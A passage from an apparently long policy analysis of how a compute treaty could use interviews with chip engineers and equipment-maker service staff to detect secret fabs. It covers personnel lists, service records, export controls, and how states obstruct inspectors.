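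### How much the choice of names matters

Suppose a state lists 2,000 people, 100 of whom know about a secret fab, and an interview with one of those 100 has a 10 per cent chance of exposing it. An interview with someone chosen at random from the list then has a 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005, chance of exposing the fab. The chance that at least one of 60 such interviews exposes it is 1 − 0.995^60, or about 26 per cent.

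Inspectors can do better by choosing people according to their jobs. If all 100 people who know are among the 400 in the most relevant jobs, drawing only from those 400 raises the share who know from 5 to 25 per cent. Together, 60 interviews would then have about a 78 per cent chance of success. For a 95 per cent chance, inspectors would need about 120 interviews from the smaller group, or about 600 from the full list.

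| Whom inspectors choose from | Share who know | Chance of success in 60 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| The full list | 5% | 26% |
| The most relevant jobs | 25% | 78% |
| The full list, with half of those who know left off | 2.6% | 14% |
| The full list, with all of those who know left off | 0% | 0% |

The last row gives the strongest reason to work on the list itself. If the state leaves off everyone who knows about the secret fab, more interviews or better questions won't help, although the people on the list might still mention a missing colleague.

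All these figures assume that each interview has an independent chance of success. Coaching could make that assumption badly wrong. In the extreme case, there is a 90 per cent chance that the government's coaching works on all the witnesses and a 10 per cent chance that it works on none. Sixty interviews would then have at most a 10 per cent chance of producing even one success, however well inspectors choose the witnesses.

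### Former staff, contractors and people abroad

A list of current employees would miss the people a secret project is most likely to recruit. The Shenzhen project hired recently retired engineers, and Intel's workforce has shrunk by about 40,000 since 2023. States should therefore list anyone who held a key post in the past ten years. The ten-year limit is a compromise, because older experience is less useful for the newest chips but could be enough for a cruder fab. Employers often lose touch with former staff, so the government would have to fill the gaps from tax or pension records.

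The list should also cover contractors and staff of state research institutes. Newser's *China Is Working on a 'Manhattan Project' for Chips* reports that China's lithography effort involved thousands of engineers across state institutes and companies. A declaration limited to companies that sell chips would have left out many of them.

People who work abroad should appear on two lists, one from the country where they work and one from their country of citizenship, so that inspectors can compare the lists. A government may not know where all its citizens work, so a mismatch would be a reason to ask questions, not evidence of cheating. American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export that requires a licence, as Scher and colleagues note, so American chip companies should already have records of which foreign staff have had access to such technology.

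Taiwan is a special problem because TSMC's most important staff are there and it would probably not be a formal party to the treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already admits nuclear inspectors through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, and they suggest a similar arrangement for chips. Taiwan could submit its personnel list the same way, though Beijing might object to any wording that treated Taiwan as a state.

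### What each entry should contain

An entry needs enough detail to let inspectors find the right person and notice when he moves:

- a permanent reference number, along with the person's name, earlier names and date of birth
- his role, described by what he does and not by his job title
- his legal employer and, if different, the organisation that pays or directs him
- the building where he normally works
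- the manufacturing processes he has worked on
- every job change in the past ten years, with dates and the next employer if known.

The declaration needs separate lines for employer and workplace because a contractor may work for one company inside another's plant. Separate lines also make a front company easier to spot. *Peking erzielt Durchbruch im Feldzug gegen Europas Chip-Vormacht* (Vogel, 2026) describes an "invisible" firm in China's lithography effort.

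Names alone would have been of little use in Shenzhen, where the recruits' aliases were meant to fool even other workers in the facility, according to NewsX. A state that issues false ID cards can also give inspectors false documents. Inspectors could photograph or fingerprint people while they still work at a declared plant. They could then recognise an engineer working elsewhere under another name, but only if they met him again. A leak would do more harm if the records included fingerprints, so inspectors should probably take them only from people in the first few jobs in the table.

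The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give states 120 days to submit their first register of AI chips and require an update at least every 90 days. The same timetable would suit a list of chip workers. An engineer might disappear for three months before a state had to report it, but that delay is short compared with the years it takes to build a fab.

### Finding the missing names

Inspectors can start by checking a state's declaration against records that companies keep for other reasons. Badge logs show who enters a plant, payrolls show who works there, and the machines record who changed their settings. If someone regularly approves changes to a lithography process but is not in the declaration, the state has to explain why. Inspectors can also compare similar plants. A fab with half as many yield engineers as others of its size may be unusually efficient, or it may have sent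 some of them elsewhere.

Public information can help identify people who have left key jobs. Patents, conference papers and professional profiles can show that an engineer once held such a job, and if a specialist suddenly stops publishing, that may be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that their work had become secret. Scher notes that the IAEA routinely analyses scientific literature and suggests doing the same for AI research. He also mentions using financial intelligence to detect hiring, which could be easier when recruiters offer unusual benefits. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports that China offered returning chip specialists housing subsidies and bonuses.

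Inspectors can estimate how many names are missing from a state's declaration by compiling a second list. If the state declares A people, the inspectors independently find B, and m people appear on both lists, the total is roughly A × B / m. Suppose the state declares 2,000 people and the inspectors find 300, of whom 270 are on the state's list. The estimated total is then about 2,220, which means about 220 names are missing. Biologists use this method to count fish, but it works less well here because a state would also try to remove the people it hides from public records and other public sources. The true number of missing names would therefore probably be higher than the estimate.

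A simpler check would be for the treaty to require each state to notify everyone it lists. An engineer in a key job who received no notice would then know that his government had left him out. He might not report the omission, but the government would have to consider that he could.

Leaving someone who plainly qualifies out of a declaration should count as a breach in itself, so that inspectors don't have to prove that a secret fab exists. But honest companies will make mistakes, so states should have a few weeks to correct an entry without penalty.

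### Keeping the list safe

A list of the world's best chip engineers would be very useful to recruiters. China's lithography project has already shown how valuable such people are, and Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) quotes a China watcher who called the transfer of skills a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. Spies could use the list to decide whom to approach, and the killings of Iranian scientists show that an enemy could use it to choose whom to kill.

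Article X of the draft treaty prohibits withholding information from the United States and China. Applied to personnel declarations, this rule would give each government the other's list, as well as the names of key staff in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. A workable treaty would need an exception for personnel data.

Inspectors don't need names for most of their work. A neutral office could hold the full list and give inspectors a version with only reference numbers, jobs and sites. Inspectors would use that version to choose whom to interview, and the office would then release only those people's names. Ilhan and colleagues recommend neutral verifiers and privacy-preserving ways of sharing data for chip manufacturing in general. One such method, private set intersection, lets two parties find the names their lists have in common without revealing the rest. Inspectors could use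 it to compare the state's list with their own.

The office should also record every time someone looks up a name, and could add a few different invented people to each copy it releases. If a recruiter wrote to one of them, the office would know which copy had leaked. IAEA staff already face criminal penalties for leaks, according to Scher and colleagues, and the same should apply here. These measures would not undo the damage once a list had leaked, which is a good reason to leave out home addresses and relatives' names.

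Privacy law would shape the list but not necessarily prevent it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which protects ASML's staff in the Netherlands, allows employers to hand over personal data to meet a legal duty, so governments would have to write the declaration into law. The regulation also limits the data to what is necessary, gives people a right to see and correct their entries, restricts transfers outside the EU and gives fingerprints extra protection. China's Personal Information Protection Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval, but it allows transfers under treaties. In the United States, the Privacy Act restricts what federal agencies can disclose about citizens and permanent residents. Congress would probably also need to exempt the list from freedom-of-information requests, as it did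 for some information collected under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The law offers less protection against a worker's own government. Scher warns that states could misuse monitoring of researchers for political repression, and a register of job changes would help a government stop its engineers from resigning or emigrating. A treaty could state that being on the list does not limit where a person may work or travel. An authoritarian government could ignore that rule, but it probably already knows who its best chip engineers are.

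## Service engineers of chip-equipment makers as witnesses

Most people on such a list would work for the organisations under inspection, but field-service engineers work for the companies that make the machines. They install, repair and tune those machines inside customers' fabs. Five companies matter most. ASML makes lithography machines. Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan make machines that add and remove layers of material, among other equipment. The American firm KLA makes machines that inspect and measure wafers.

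Service engineers from chip-equipment makers could tell inspectors a good deal about a fab. But since 2022 the United States has been trying to keep these engineers out of China's most advanced fabs.

### What the engineers do and see

According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' fabs to do preventive maintenance, calibrate machines and swap parts. For example, when the laser that supplies the light in a deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machine wears out, an ASML engineer replaces it. Fabs run day and night and lose money whenever a machine stops, so a manager has to let the engineer in quickly, even if he would rather not have a visitor.

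A service engineer learns where his company's machines are and roughly how heavily they are used. He would probably know if one had been moved, because someone has to reinstall and recalibrate it. He knows much less about the chips the machines make and may not know who buys them.

A service engineer could help inspectors catch a state that makes chips on undeclared machines inside a declared fab. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that inspectors look for secret rooms, check the fab's purchases and watch its gates for incoming machine parts. An engineer who had repaired one of the undeclared machines could simply tell them about it.

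Few public figures exist on service staff. ASML's published headcount does not separate service engineers from other staff or show how many work in China. An undated copy of ASML's jobs page mentions 12 customer-support sites there. *ASML to Add 300 Staff in China This Year* (Liu, 2026) reports that the company planned to recruit about 300 people in China in 2026, including customer-service, technical-support and installation engineers.

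### Records that can confirm a witness

Machines log their faults and running time, and service companies keep reports of visits and orders for parts. Inspectors could check an engineer's memory against these records and ask the engineer to explain them.

| Question | What the engineer may know | Records to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the machine? | The building and room where he repaired it | Installation and visit reports |
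| Has anyone moved it? | Whether he or a colleague had to recalibrate it | Calibration history, gaps in the log |
| How hard does it run? | How often it stops and wears out parts | Running hours, wafer counts |
| Which parts does it use? | What he replaced, and when | Orders, returned parts |

In an invented example, a fab has ten lithography machines of the same kind. Each exposes 200 wafers an hour when running and runs 80 per cent of the time, so together they make 1,152,000 exposures in a 30-day month. If each finished wafer needs 40 exposures on these machines, that is enough for 28,800 wafers. If the fab declared only 25,000, inspectors would want to know about the other 3,800. Test wafers and repeated steps might account for them, and a service engineer would know whether the machines had been giving enough trouble to explain that many.

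Suppliers can get some of this information without visiting the fab. Their engineers can diagnose faults remotely if the customer allows the connection, though a customer may refuse in order to protect its process settings. An operator could also alter a log stored in its own fab, but it has less control over what the supplier knows about parts. ASML reuses 90 per cent of the parts that come back from customers and its own factories, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Wear on a returned part is physical evidence of use.

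### The American withdrawal of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US government announced new controls on chip technology for China. Among other things, they restricted what "US persons" could do to help develop or produce certain advanced chips there, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) explained. The term covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies.

Applied Materials, KLA and Lam began or prepared to withdraw employees from YMTC, China's most advanced maker of memory chips, within about a week. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* attributes this to people familiar with the plans. According to an account published by WITA, a Washington trade association, American toolmakers pulled all support staff from nearly every Chinese chipmaker they served, including YMTC, the memory maker CXMT and SMIC, which makes processors.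 Lam estimated that the restrictions could cost it up to $2.5 billion in 2023.

The South China Morning Post reported that ASML, though Dutch, told its American employees, including green-card holders, to stop serving customers in China until further notice. Semiconductor Digest reported that Americans, some of them senior managers, had resigned from Chinese chip companies.

The rule removed many of the people who would have made the best witnesses, because American citizens and green-card holders had a right to live outside the Chinese government's reach, unlike most of the Chinese colleagues who stayed.

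The fabs kept operating after losing some of their service engineers. In 2023 SMIC made a 7-nanometre processor for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, a more advanced chip than the controls were meant to allow. The bill that American legislators introduced in April 2026 still lists SMIC, YMTC and CXMT among the companies trying to produce advanced chips. But this is weak evidence about what a complete ban on servicing would do, because ASML and Tokyo Electron continued to service their machines. Washington also restricted sales of new equipment, so it is hard to separate the effect of losing engineers from that of losing access to new machines.

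### Servicing rules at the end of 2026

American controls on chipmaking equipment have not changed substantially since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk. The Netherlands requires ASML to get a licence before exporting its more advanced immersion machines, the best of the DUV type (van Gerven, 2026, *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*). But the Dutch and Japanese governments still let their companies service equipment in Chinese fabs, including equipment the companies could no longer sell there.

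The MATCH Act, introduced in April, would close that gap. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), counts almost any help as servicing, including remote diagnosis, software updates and training. Allies would have 150 days, extendable once by up to 90 days, to stop such work at the Chinese facilities the bill covers. After that, the United States would impose its own ban on their companies.

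Legislators softened the House bill later that month. Companies would still need a licence to service equipment in the covered facilities, but officials would no longer have to refuse it as a matter of policy, Freifeld reported for Reuters. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April.

The US bill to curb ASML's sales to China is not yet law. By 8 December supporters had tied it to the annual defence bill, but Senator Ruben Gallego said it was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was travelling to Washington to oppose it. He had told parliament in November that ASML could be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*, 2026).

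### The case for using them as witnesses

Equipment makers can give inspectors records that the host state doesn't control, as Iraq's foreign suppliers did for UNSCOM. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States could require their chip-equipment makers to declare their service engineers and the fabs each one had visited. If China left an engineer off its own personnel declaration, inspectors could still find him in ASML's records.

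Inspectors could question some of these engineers without China's cooperation. ASML may send specialists from the Netherlands or elsewhere for some difficult repairs, and they go home afterwards. A Dutch specialist's family is in the Netherlands, so inspectors would not have to get relatives out first, as they would have had to in Iraq. These specialists have probably also worked in more fabs than a resident engineer, who may spend years in one.

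Scher and colleagues include hardware vendors among the people whose interviews could reveal undeclared data centres. Scher and Thiergart would make employee interviews part of fab inspections. Service engineers are an obvious addition to both groups, because they know the facility but don't work for its operator.

### Why many of them might not talk

Few service engineers in China are specialists sent from the Netherlands. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire people directly for work in China instead of sending staff from home. Equipment makers also commonly use subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese companies. A subcontractor's engineer has no foreign employer, and even one on ASML's payroll may have parents and children in Shanghai. The Chinese government could pressure either of them much as it could the fab's own staff.

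An engineer who answers inspectors' questions could also face prosecution in China. China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data that bear on national security, and the output of an advanced fab could easily qualify. A treaty could require China to exempt answers to inspectors, but the engineer would still have to believe that the exemption would protect him years later.

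It might be safer to ask as little as possible of local engineers individually. If the treaty required companies to send an agreed set of service records to inspectors automatically, no engineer would have to decide whether to report a machine. Inspectors could save private interviews for people outside China and ask local staff mainly to explain the records. Inspectors would learn less this way, particularly about anything the engineers had noticed but not written down.

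Chipmakers usually bind equipment makers to secrecy because process settings are valuable to competitors. A treaty could override those contracts, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would for whistleblowers, but limit the questions to machines and parts. A chipmaker might accept an inspector learning how long a machine ran, but not what settings it used.

Equipment makers' fear of losing sales is harder to deal with. Daily Sabah reports that China accounted for 41 per cent of ASML's sales in 2024 and 33 per cent in 2025, and that the company expected about 20 per cent in 2026. A fab that thinks its service engineer reports to inspectors has a reason to buy its next machine from someone else. The treaty would therefore have to put the same duty on Chinese equipment makers such as Naura and AMEC. Their engineers would be no more independent than the fab's staff, but a fab could not avoid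 reporting by switching suppliers.

A secret fab might never call in a foreign service engineer. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition machines are already at or near the level advanced chips require, though China would struggle to build enough of them quickly. Unauthorised vendors sell copied parts, and a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply light sources for ASML's machines. The fab could also hire former ASML engineers, as the Shenzhen lithography project did. Lithography is the main area where China has no comparable machine of its own, so if inspectors can follow only one group of service engineers after they change jobs, it should be those who know ASML's machines.

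AI could also reduce the need for service engineers to visit. ASML's support engineers already use it for machine diagnostics, according to ASML's *Annual Report 2025*, and a fab with good manuals and a capable AI system could probably diagnose more faults itself. It would still need replacement parts, so orders for them may remain useful evidence even if engineers stop visiting.

### Denying service or keeping witnesses

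Supporters of a servicing ban want to slow China's advanced fabs. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think the fabs' machines would be inoperable within a year without engineers from ASML and Tokyo Electron. ChinaTalk itself expects the fabs to keep running, because the local engineers would stay and repair the same machines for higher pay. It thinks replacement parts would be a bigger problem, and nobody seems to know how strictly Washington would try to block shipments of them.

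If ChinaTalk is right, a ban would be more likely to end the engineer's employment with a foreign company than to deprive the fab of his skill. He would still work in the fab, but for a Chinese company, and ASML would no longer receive his reports. Inspectors would lose the records that make him more useful to them than any other employee.

A ban might also speed up the change to Chinese machines. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limits on sales would push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Dassen has an obvious interest in saying so, since ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). But his argument is plausible, and ASML's engineers would not visit the Chinese machines that replaced ASML's own.

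Even the threat of a ban makes parts orders weaker evidence of hidden machines. Suppose a company has 40 declared machines, each of which normally uses one of a certain part a year, and it orders 52. The extra 12 could be for hidden machines, but an honest company would also have strong reason to stockpile parts in case the supplier has to stop delivering. The MATCH Act itself warns that China may stockpile equipment before the deadline.

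Losing these witnesses matters more if a treaty is likely. No inspectorate exists yet to interview the engineers, so for now a ban would deprive the United States only of a possible source of evidence. A government that expects no agreement could reasonably prefer to slow the fabs, but one that hopes for an agreement within a few years should be more reluctant to impose a ban, because equipment makers that had closed their Chinese offices could not quickly replace the staff or fill the gap in their records.

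Under the softer House text, officials could compromise by licensing servicing on condition that the company report where each machine is, how long it runs and which parts it uses. But if the United States imposed this condition unilaterally, China would have good reason to treat every service engineer as an American informant, and might expel the foreign ones.

A compute treaty could make the same exchange by consent. Declared fabs would get engineers and parts in return for the records, and undeclared fabs would get neither. Inspectors would lose very little if a secret fab were denied service, because an equipment maker that obeyed the treaty would never have sent engineers there.

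## How states obstruct interviews and what a chip treaty could do about it

Governments can coach, hide or frighten specialists, which is one reason to value an equipment maker's records, such as parts orders, as well as interviews. Governments have interfered when writing the list of specialists, and before, during and after interviews.

| When | What happened | How it might look in a chip treaty |
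|---|---|---|
| Writing the list | Iraq named 10 of more than 150 biological weapons staff and sent other names late | Lists confined to declared plants, vague job titles, aliases |
| Before the interview | Iraq coached witnesses, Syria denied an inspector a visa, Iran withheld Fakhrizadeh | Exit bans, sudden transfers, warnings about state secrets |
| During the interview | Iraqi minders sat in, and witnesses insisted on tape recorders | A company lawyer who objects to questions |
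| After the interview | Iraqi witnesses kept tapes that their government could ask for | Debriefing, a stalled career, prosecution for leaking secrets |

A state can interfere most easily early on, by keeping inspectors from learning that a specialist exists, because that person then doesn't need a script or a minder. Banning one tactic may lead the state to switch to another. When Iraqi witnesses began to attend interviews without minders in 2003, for example, several brought tape recorders.

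### Lists that leave people out

A state can leave specialists off its list so that inspectors have nobody to ask about their work, and if caught, it can blame a clerical error. It can also submit the list late to use up inspectors' time. Inspections under a compute treaty would not face an invasion date, but delay would still matter after a tip, because a government that says it needs three weeks to update its list can use that time to prepare the people on it.

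Harack and colleagues warn that a state could also overload a verification system with too many declarations, or overly complex ones, and suggest that treaties limit both. A state declaring its chip workers, for example, could hide the 50 important names in a list of 40,000.

If inspectors choose witnesses by job, a state can hide a process integration engineer from them by listing the engineer as a "technical consultant". Aliases defeat comparisons between lists, and second passports can too. Two people familiar with China's recruitment drive told Reuters that some naturalised citizens of other countries received Chinese passports and kept their foreign ones, although China officially prohibits dual citizenship. An engineer with two passports could appear on one country's list under one identity and work in another country under the other.

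A cheating state's most useful tactic may not require a lie. If a treaty requires it to list only the staff of declared fabs, it can do so truthfully and leave out everyone at a secret one. Engineers who moved there would drop off the next update. The remedy is to make states list former staff too, as resolution 1441 required of Iraq. But honest lists would also have gaps in their records of former staff. European privacy laws limit ASML's ability to track its former employees, so a truthful Dutch list might be as vague about them as a dishonest Chinese one.

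A government might also argue that the names of staff at a fab with military customers are state secrets. Harack and colleagues describe a technique called cryptographic escrow that could help. A state commits to information on a certain date without revealing it, and can reveal parts of it later. For a personnel declaration, the state would hand over a sealed digital fingerprint of each sensitive entry when the treaty began. If inspectors later had grounds to ask about one plant, the state would open the entries for that plant, and inspectors could check them against the fingerprints to see whether anyone had changed them.

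Sealing a personnel list stops the state from rewriting it after learning what inspectors suspect. This is useful because Iraq kept adjusting its declarations to match what it thought the inspectors knew. The state can still omit people from a sealed list as easily as from an open one.

### Witnesses who can't travel

Intimidation works partly because the state doesn't have to make an explicit threat. A scientist who believes his family is at risk will behave as if someone had told him so, and inspectors will find no letter or recording. Coaching also leaves few traces.

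Travel controls are more visible, and China already has several. People doing AI work that Beijing considers strategically important reportedly need official approval to go abroad, including those at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that companies are asking top researchers to hand over their passports. Beijing also stopped the co-founders of Manus, an AI company that moved from China to Singapore, from leaving China.

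Those reports concern AI staff, but newer rules could also apply to chip engineers. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* notes that outbound investment rules in force since 1 July restrict sending technical personnel across borders. Broader exit rules followed on 15 September, as ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reported that day.

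According to *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou 2026), the Chinese government can stop a citizen from leaving the country if he has broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Such a ban has no fixed time limit. Officials must normally explain a ban in writing, but they don't have to tell the person if notice might affect national security or a criminal investigation. An engineer on his way to an interview in Geneva might therefore learn of his ban at the airport.

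A specialist interviewed abroad could also be barred from leaving China again after he came home. China can impose an exit ban of six months to three years on a returning citizen who has acted illegally abroad in a way that endangers its national security or interests. If Chinese law still treated answers to inspectors as leaks, the interview itself could be the illegal act.

None of this is evidence of cheating. Beijing wants to stop rivals from hiring its experts, and Harack and colleagues point out that the Manhattan Project also limited its scientists' travel and contacts. But if a treaty relied on interviews abroad, each country would need to write an exemption into its law before the treaty took effect. An informal assurance would do little, as Iraq's promise to "encourage" its scientists shows.

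A state can also make a witness unavailable at home by transferring him, or by saying he is ill or dead. These excuses work because they are sometimes true. Syria's new authorities had little reason to hide Assad's staff, but they still could not produce everyone inspectors asked for. A treaty could require the state to tell inspectors within a week where a transferred witness now works, arrange a short video call with anyone who is ill, and provide a death certificate for anyone who has died. A government could forge a certificate, but inspectors could investigate whether it was genuine.

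Inspectors may be unable to reach the engineer directly. Huawei employees on chip teams often sleep at work and can't go home during the week, according to Reuters, and the company restricts phones on the more sensitive teams. Inspectors who wanted to speak to such a person would have to ask his employer to make him available.

### Trade secrets, compartments and modesty

A minder can be effective without speaking, because the witness knows the minder is listening. In a fab, the minder would often be a company lawyer. He would have real secrets to protect, since a competitor could use the fab's process settings, and he would object to an awkward question in the same words whether he was protecting those secrets or hiding a violation.

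The problem would arise in the United States too. An engineer might need an export licence to explain a process to a Chinese inspector, and his lawyer would tell him to say as little as possible. The treaty's parties would have to authorise answers in advance on agreed subjects, such as staff movements, deliveries and output, and exclude process settings.

Dividing a project into compartments, as Huawei does, is harder to counter because witnesses can honestly deny knowing about other parts of it. An etch engineer on such a project might know nothing about a second fab, but he might know that two colleagues had left in March, and a warehouse worker might know that spare parts had gone to an unfamiliar address. Inspectors would have to piece together such details from many interviews, which is slow and produces false leads.

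Witnesses can also pretend to be less competent than they are. Tucker reports that Iraqi engineers often acted poorly trained and equipped so that inspectors would expect less of them. In a fab, this tactic could hide chips. About 60 of the largest AI processors fit on a wafer, so a plant that processes 10,000 wafers has 420,000 good processors if 70 per cent of them work. If its engineers convince inspectors that only 60 per cent work, the plant has to account for only 360,000 and could secretly divert the other 60,000. Inspectors could catch this by testing a random sample of finished wafers themselves.

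### Debriefing and punishment

A witness who expects his manager to question him after an interview will be careful about what he says during it. The government can also make everyone else in the plant careful by punishing one person, as long as they all know what happened to him.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts mistreatment of whistleblowers as a violation by the state. It would be easy to write a treaty that extends that protection to everyone inspectors interview, but difficult to enforce it, because retaliation such as a missed promotion looks like an ordinary personnel decision.

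Inspectors could check for retaliation by choosing interviewees at random. If they interview 200 people from a list of 400, the two halves should have similar careers over the following year. Suppose 24 of those interviewed lose their jobs, against 10 of the others. So large a gap would rarely occur by chance, and the government would have to explain it. However, the comparison would miss a single act of revenge against one informant, which is probably the most common kind of retaliation.

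### Choosing witnesses without exposing them

Random selection would mainly protect witnesses from suspicion. If inspectors want to see five engineers because of a tip, they can also invite 95 others at random, so that each person invited has only a 5 per cent chance of being a target. The drawback is 95 extra interviews. Inviting back only the people who had said something interesting would expose them, so inspectors would also have to recall some who had not.

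Both governments could contribute sealed random numbers that together determine the names drawn. This would prove that nobody had rigged the draw, but it would also prevent inspectors from slipping in their five targets. Inspectors could add those names if they ran the draw privately, but the host government would suspect them of doing so every time.

Interviewing everyone in a role avoids this, since the target is interviewed along with all his colleagues. This is practical for a short list. If each interview takes two interviewers and an interpreter half a day, 2,000 interviews need 3,000 working days, or about 14 people for a year. Interviewing all 84,000 TSMC employees would take about 570 people for a year. The weakness is that the state knows exactly whom to coach. Interviewing a whole team on the same day would at least keep its members from comparing notes, but a team of 30 would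 need 15 sets of interviewers.

Neither method stops a government from coaching the few people who know about a violation. A government could also move those people out of their roles before the interviews begin, so inspectors need the right to interview people who have recently left those roles.

The equal-length visits that Baker and colleagues suggest waste time on people with nothing to report, and the visits don't protect informants if inspectors act too quickly on what they hear. Suppose an engineer mentions a warehouse on Monday and inspectors search it on Wednesday. The government could identify the engineer by working out which of Monday's witnesses knew about the warehouse. Waiting protects the engineer but gives the state time to empty the building. The cylinders near Aleppo disappeared during a five-month wait. Inspectors could mix such searches with routine ones, though the draft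 treaty would limit them to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country.

### Where people talk and where they go afterwards

A neutral site can be inside the country. The inspectors' building that Baker and colleagues propose could be near the employer's offices, which would cost little and get around exit bans. It would protect the conversation, but the witness would be unprotected once he went home that evening. His government might also make him carry a hidden recorder. Inspectors could search visitors and have them leave all their devices outside, although an engineer who hadn't volunteered might resent being treated like a spy.

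Inspectors should make their own recording, since UNMOVIC's interviewers often disagreed about what they had heard. The witness would not get a copy, so he could truthfully tell his government that he had no tape to give it. He could still return to check the transcript. A loyal witness, however, would lose the chance to prove with a tape that he gave nothing away. Recordings can also leak, and a stolen archive of frank interviews would do more damage than a stolen list of names.

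Asylum creates a problem in chipmaking that it did not create in Iraq. The United States did not need Iraqi anthrax specialists, but an American chipmaker might be eager to hire a leading Chinese lithography engineer. If he settled in a country with advanced fabs, China would see the treaty, perhaps correctly, as a recruitment scheme. Harack and colleagues mention permanent sanctuary for whistleblowers and their families in a non-aligned third country. A country without a chip industry would suit best, though some engineers would be reluctant to give up their profession for safety.

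Asylum could also attract people who invent stories, as Curveball did. Baker and colleagues would pay whistleblowers only when someone could independently confirm what they reported. That rule works for money but is harsher for asylum, because a witness whose true story nobody can confirm may be in just as much danger. Inspectors could take in the witness and their family temporarily while checking the story.

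An engineer who takes his wife and children with him to a two-day interview strongly suggests that he may not return. If the treaty invited every witness to bring his family, doing so would reveal less, but the trips would cost much more and the government would fear losing whole departments.

Reciprocal rights would discourage some abuse, since a government whose inspectors bullied Chinese engineers could expect its own engineers to be treated the same way. But they would also make it easy for interviews to collapse. If China blocked a witness and the United States blocked one in return, both governments could soon have a plausible excuse for blocking everyone.

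Scher proposes an easier measure, in which leaders publicly call taking part in a covert AI project a serious offence, even on a superior's orders. The precedent is a 1973 directive in which the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A head of government could similarly order specialists to attend interviews and answer truthfully. Even if private instructions contradicted the leader's public statement, an engineer could at least quote it to his manager.

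### What a refusal means

An engineer may refuse an interview because he distrusts foreigners, because a lawyer advised against it, because he fears being targeted for assassination, or because his government told him to refuse. He would use the same words in each case, and asking for his reason wouldn't help, because the government could also have told him what to say.

Several refusals are more informative than one. Suppose about 10 per cent of engineers normally decline, but 12 of the 40 whom inspectors invite at a particular fab do. If each engineer had decided independently, fewer than one in 2,000 such groups would have that many refusals. So the refusals probably had a common cause. It might be a government order, but it might also be a cautious letter from the company's lawyers or a frightening news story.

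Inspectors could look at which employees refused interviews. Refusals caused by general fear should be spread about evenly across most jobs at the plant, whereas a state hiding something mainly needs silence from the people who know about it. But the people who would know about diverted wafers also know the most valuable trade secrets, so honest refusals may cluster among them too. A government could also order some people who know nothing about the diversion to refuse, though this would raise the number of refusals and attract more attention.

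A better approach would be to require attendance but not answers. The state would have to bring every selected person to the inspectors' office, where each would decide, alone with the inspectors, whether to talk. Anyone who declined would stay as long as everyone else, so an engineer under orders to refuse could talk and then tell his superiors that he had said nothing.

This would take away most of the government's ability to check that he had obeyed, provided he trusted the office not to leak, which he might not. Democracies would also have trouble compelling attendance, although employers at declared fabs could make it a condition of the job, as many already do with security screening.

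The separation also makes it clearer what the parties to a treaty can fairly infer. The state can produce the person, so its unexplained failure to do so should count as a breach. Silence is, at least formally, the individual's choice and should not count as evidence of a secret fab. An unusual cluster of silent witnesses falls somewhere in between. A procedure in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would suit that case. It requires a government that receives a formal concern to acknowledge it within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. But the United States and China could each block a finding against itself, just as they could block a search.

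Article XII of the draft lets a party take "Protective Actions", up to military strikes, on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The text should state that refused interviews, however many, are not such evidence, because governments drew the wrong conclusion from Iraq's obstruction.

Penalties for refusing interviews are difficult to set. A cheating state will gladly accept any penalty lighter than the one for a proven violation. Matching that penalty would punish an honest state for its nervous engineers, and the state would probably start ordering them to talk from a script. It would be better to respond to a refusal by giving inspectors the engineer's badge records, the machine logs for his shifts and an extra visit to his workplace. An honest state would lose some time and privacy, but inspectors might find what a cheating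 state was trying to hide.

However, the substitute for an interview has to cover what the witness knew. Badge records from a declared fab would show when an engineer came to work there, but not what a former colleague had told him about a plant in another province.
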